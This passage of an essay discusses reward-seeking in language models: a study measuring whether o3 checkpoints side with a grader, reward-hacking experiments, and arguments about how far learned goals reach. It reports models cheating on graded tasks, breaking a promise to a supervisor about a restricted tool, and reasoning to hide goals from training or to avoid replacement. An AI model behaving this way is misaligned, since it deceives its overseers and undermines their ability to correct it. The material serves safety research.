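where logit(R) = ln(R ÷ (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful near 0 and 100 per cent, where there is little room for a percentage to move. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law, which they expected to matter little. Each copy read about 20 million tokens of these documents.

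To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. Gaps between the other parties stayed small and changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to preferences in general.

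Another test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the gap is calculated from the percentages shown.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

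The documents used for the first column of results also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while those used for the second said that the leadership wanted the task done. The later version therefore mostly followed the grader rather than its developers in both cases. The 87 per cent was close to that version's rate before it read any of the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which would explain why both rates for the earlier version were well below its starting rate.

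A fixed surface cue can't easily explain these results, because the same model changed its quotation marks or broke its promises depending on what it had learned about the grader. Its behaviour therefore depended on some concept of a grader and what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. Pushing the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

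Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks, where automatic grading is common, and they caution that a model may seek reward there but not in ordinary conversation. They also couldn't rule out a hidden difference between the documents about each party. More importantly for the scale of learned goals, the test doesn't distinguish a model that values the score for its own sake, and might care only about the next few minutes, from one that uses the score to protect some other goal and might care about the next century.

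A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explains why reward hacking also doesn't show whether a model is a reward-seeker. A model could mark every difficult test as "skip" without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker could behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well. Still, reward hacking and reward-seeking often seem to occur together. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. A weaker hacker based on another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

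### An abstract goal that ends with the task

A goal of scoring well is very abstract. Passing a test, persuading a rater and editing a score file have almost nothing in common physically, but a reward-seeker can count them all as success. Yet the goal's scope may be tiny, because the agent may not care what happens after it gets the score.

Redwood Research separates several versions of fitness-seeking by scope. The usual reward-seeker cares about the current *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward. A narrower kind cares only about the *return* on its current action, which is the quantity that basic reinforcement learning uses to strengthen that action:

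G_t = r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode. If γ is also 1, every action has the same return, so training doesn't distinguish an agent that seeks reward for the whole episode from one that chooses each action only for that action's return. The two could behave differently if returns later varied between actions. A third kind of agent, the influence-seeker, wants to keep affecting what the released model does, and would give up reward now to avoid being replaced.

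The length of an episode isn't fixed either, so the goal "a high score on this episode" could have a scope of minutes or months. A model that gets its score after writing one program has little time to do anything ambitious. But if a model regards months of work at a company as one episode, taking control of the company could become a way to score well.

Redwood Research suggests a test that could reveal the scope of a model's goals. Developers would honestly offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated computer, and would withdraw the model from use if it accepted. An agent that cares only about the current episode should accept, while an influence-seeker or a schemer should refuse in order to stay in use. The test works only if the model trusts the offer, and training a model to refuse might teach it that such offers are false.

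A goal's scope is different from the range of situations in which it is active. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable environments they could find. The model cheated on many kinds of graded task, but outside them it was no worse than ordinary Claude and refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader obvious, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused. Its cheating was abstract enough to spread to new tasks, but seemed to depend on signs of a grader. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that cheating spread even less consistently in gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Models trained to hack coding tasks also cheated in a chess evaluation,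 but sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts.

### How a goal could outgrow its training

No training task lasts for decades or covers the whole world, so training can't directly reward success on that scale. Ngo argued in 2020 that learned goals might still become large-scale, meaning that an agent would consider the effects of its choices over great distances and long periods. He reasoned that agents form goals from their concepts, which carry over to new situations. An agent rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might come to want as many resources as possible, just as some people try to influence the distant future although evolution never selected for that.

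A reader asked whether even a modest goal would become dangerous, as in the story of an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to solve a maths problem. Ngo replied that ordinary goals come with a context. If he wanted to put a cup on a table and found he first had to bring about world peace, he would give up on the cup. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure one arrives, but most people never think of the goal as "the highest possible chance of coffee". Ngo thought an AI's goals might well be limited in the same way, because such limits may be a normal part of how concepts work.

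Another reader thought the difference was in how hard an agent pursues its goal, and Ngo conceded that "large-scale" might be a poor term for something that also depends on how the agent thinks. His reply weakens the argument that any goal leads an agent to seek power. But an agent has to acquire the context that limits its goal, and developers who train it to keep going until it solves a difficult problem may be training it to ignore the point at which a person would give up.

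By 2022, Ngo and colleagues had several reasons to expect models to learn goals of broad scope. Developers will want AI systems for long projects such as scientific research, and may train them on long tasks. Models can already apply some skills to problems longer than those they trained on. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler to represent, since "follow instructions" has fewer conditions than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

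Ngo and colleagues' last reason is that deceptive alignment can protect an unwanted goal of broad scope but not a narrow one. Suppose two models have the goal of writing in rhyme, but the grader penalises rhymes. The first model's goal covers only its current answer, so it rhymes and scores badly, and training removes the goal. The second model's goal covers years to come, so if it understands its training, it writes plain prose until training ends and keeps its goal. They regard a 2024 experiment as early evidence that this can happen, because Claude models in it explicitly planned past the current episode to keep their goals from changing. The experiment shows that a model can reason beyond the current episode, but not how far into the future its preferences extend.

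This argument conflicts with Redwood Research's suggestion that unused reasoning fades. Removing a time limit makes the goal shorter to describe, but hiding the goal takes an extra step of reasoning in every episode. For reward-seeking, removing the limit may not shorten the description, because a model whose reasoning has only ever concerned the score for its present task may need no separate rule to ignore later scores.

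The scope of a model's goals may also change after training. Mallen has said that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI's motivations. Redwood Research gives two reasons why reflection could replace a short-term goal. First, even a slight long-term goal alongside the short-term one would give a model much more reason to shape its future values than wanting a high score today would. Second, "reward" is a poor guide in situations far from training, such as when a model is deciding what to do with the stars or with full control over its own reward.
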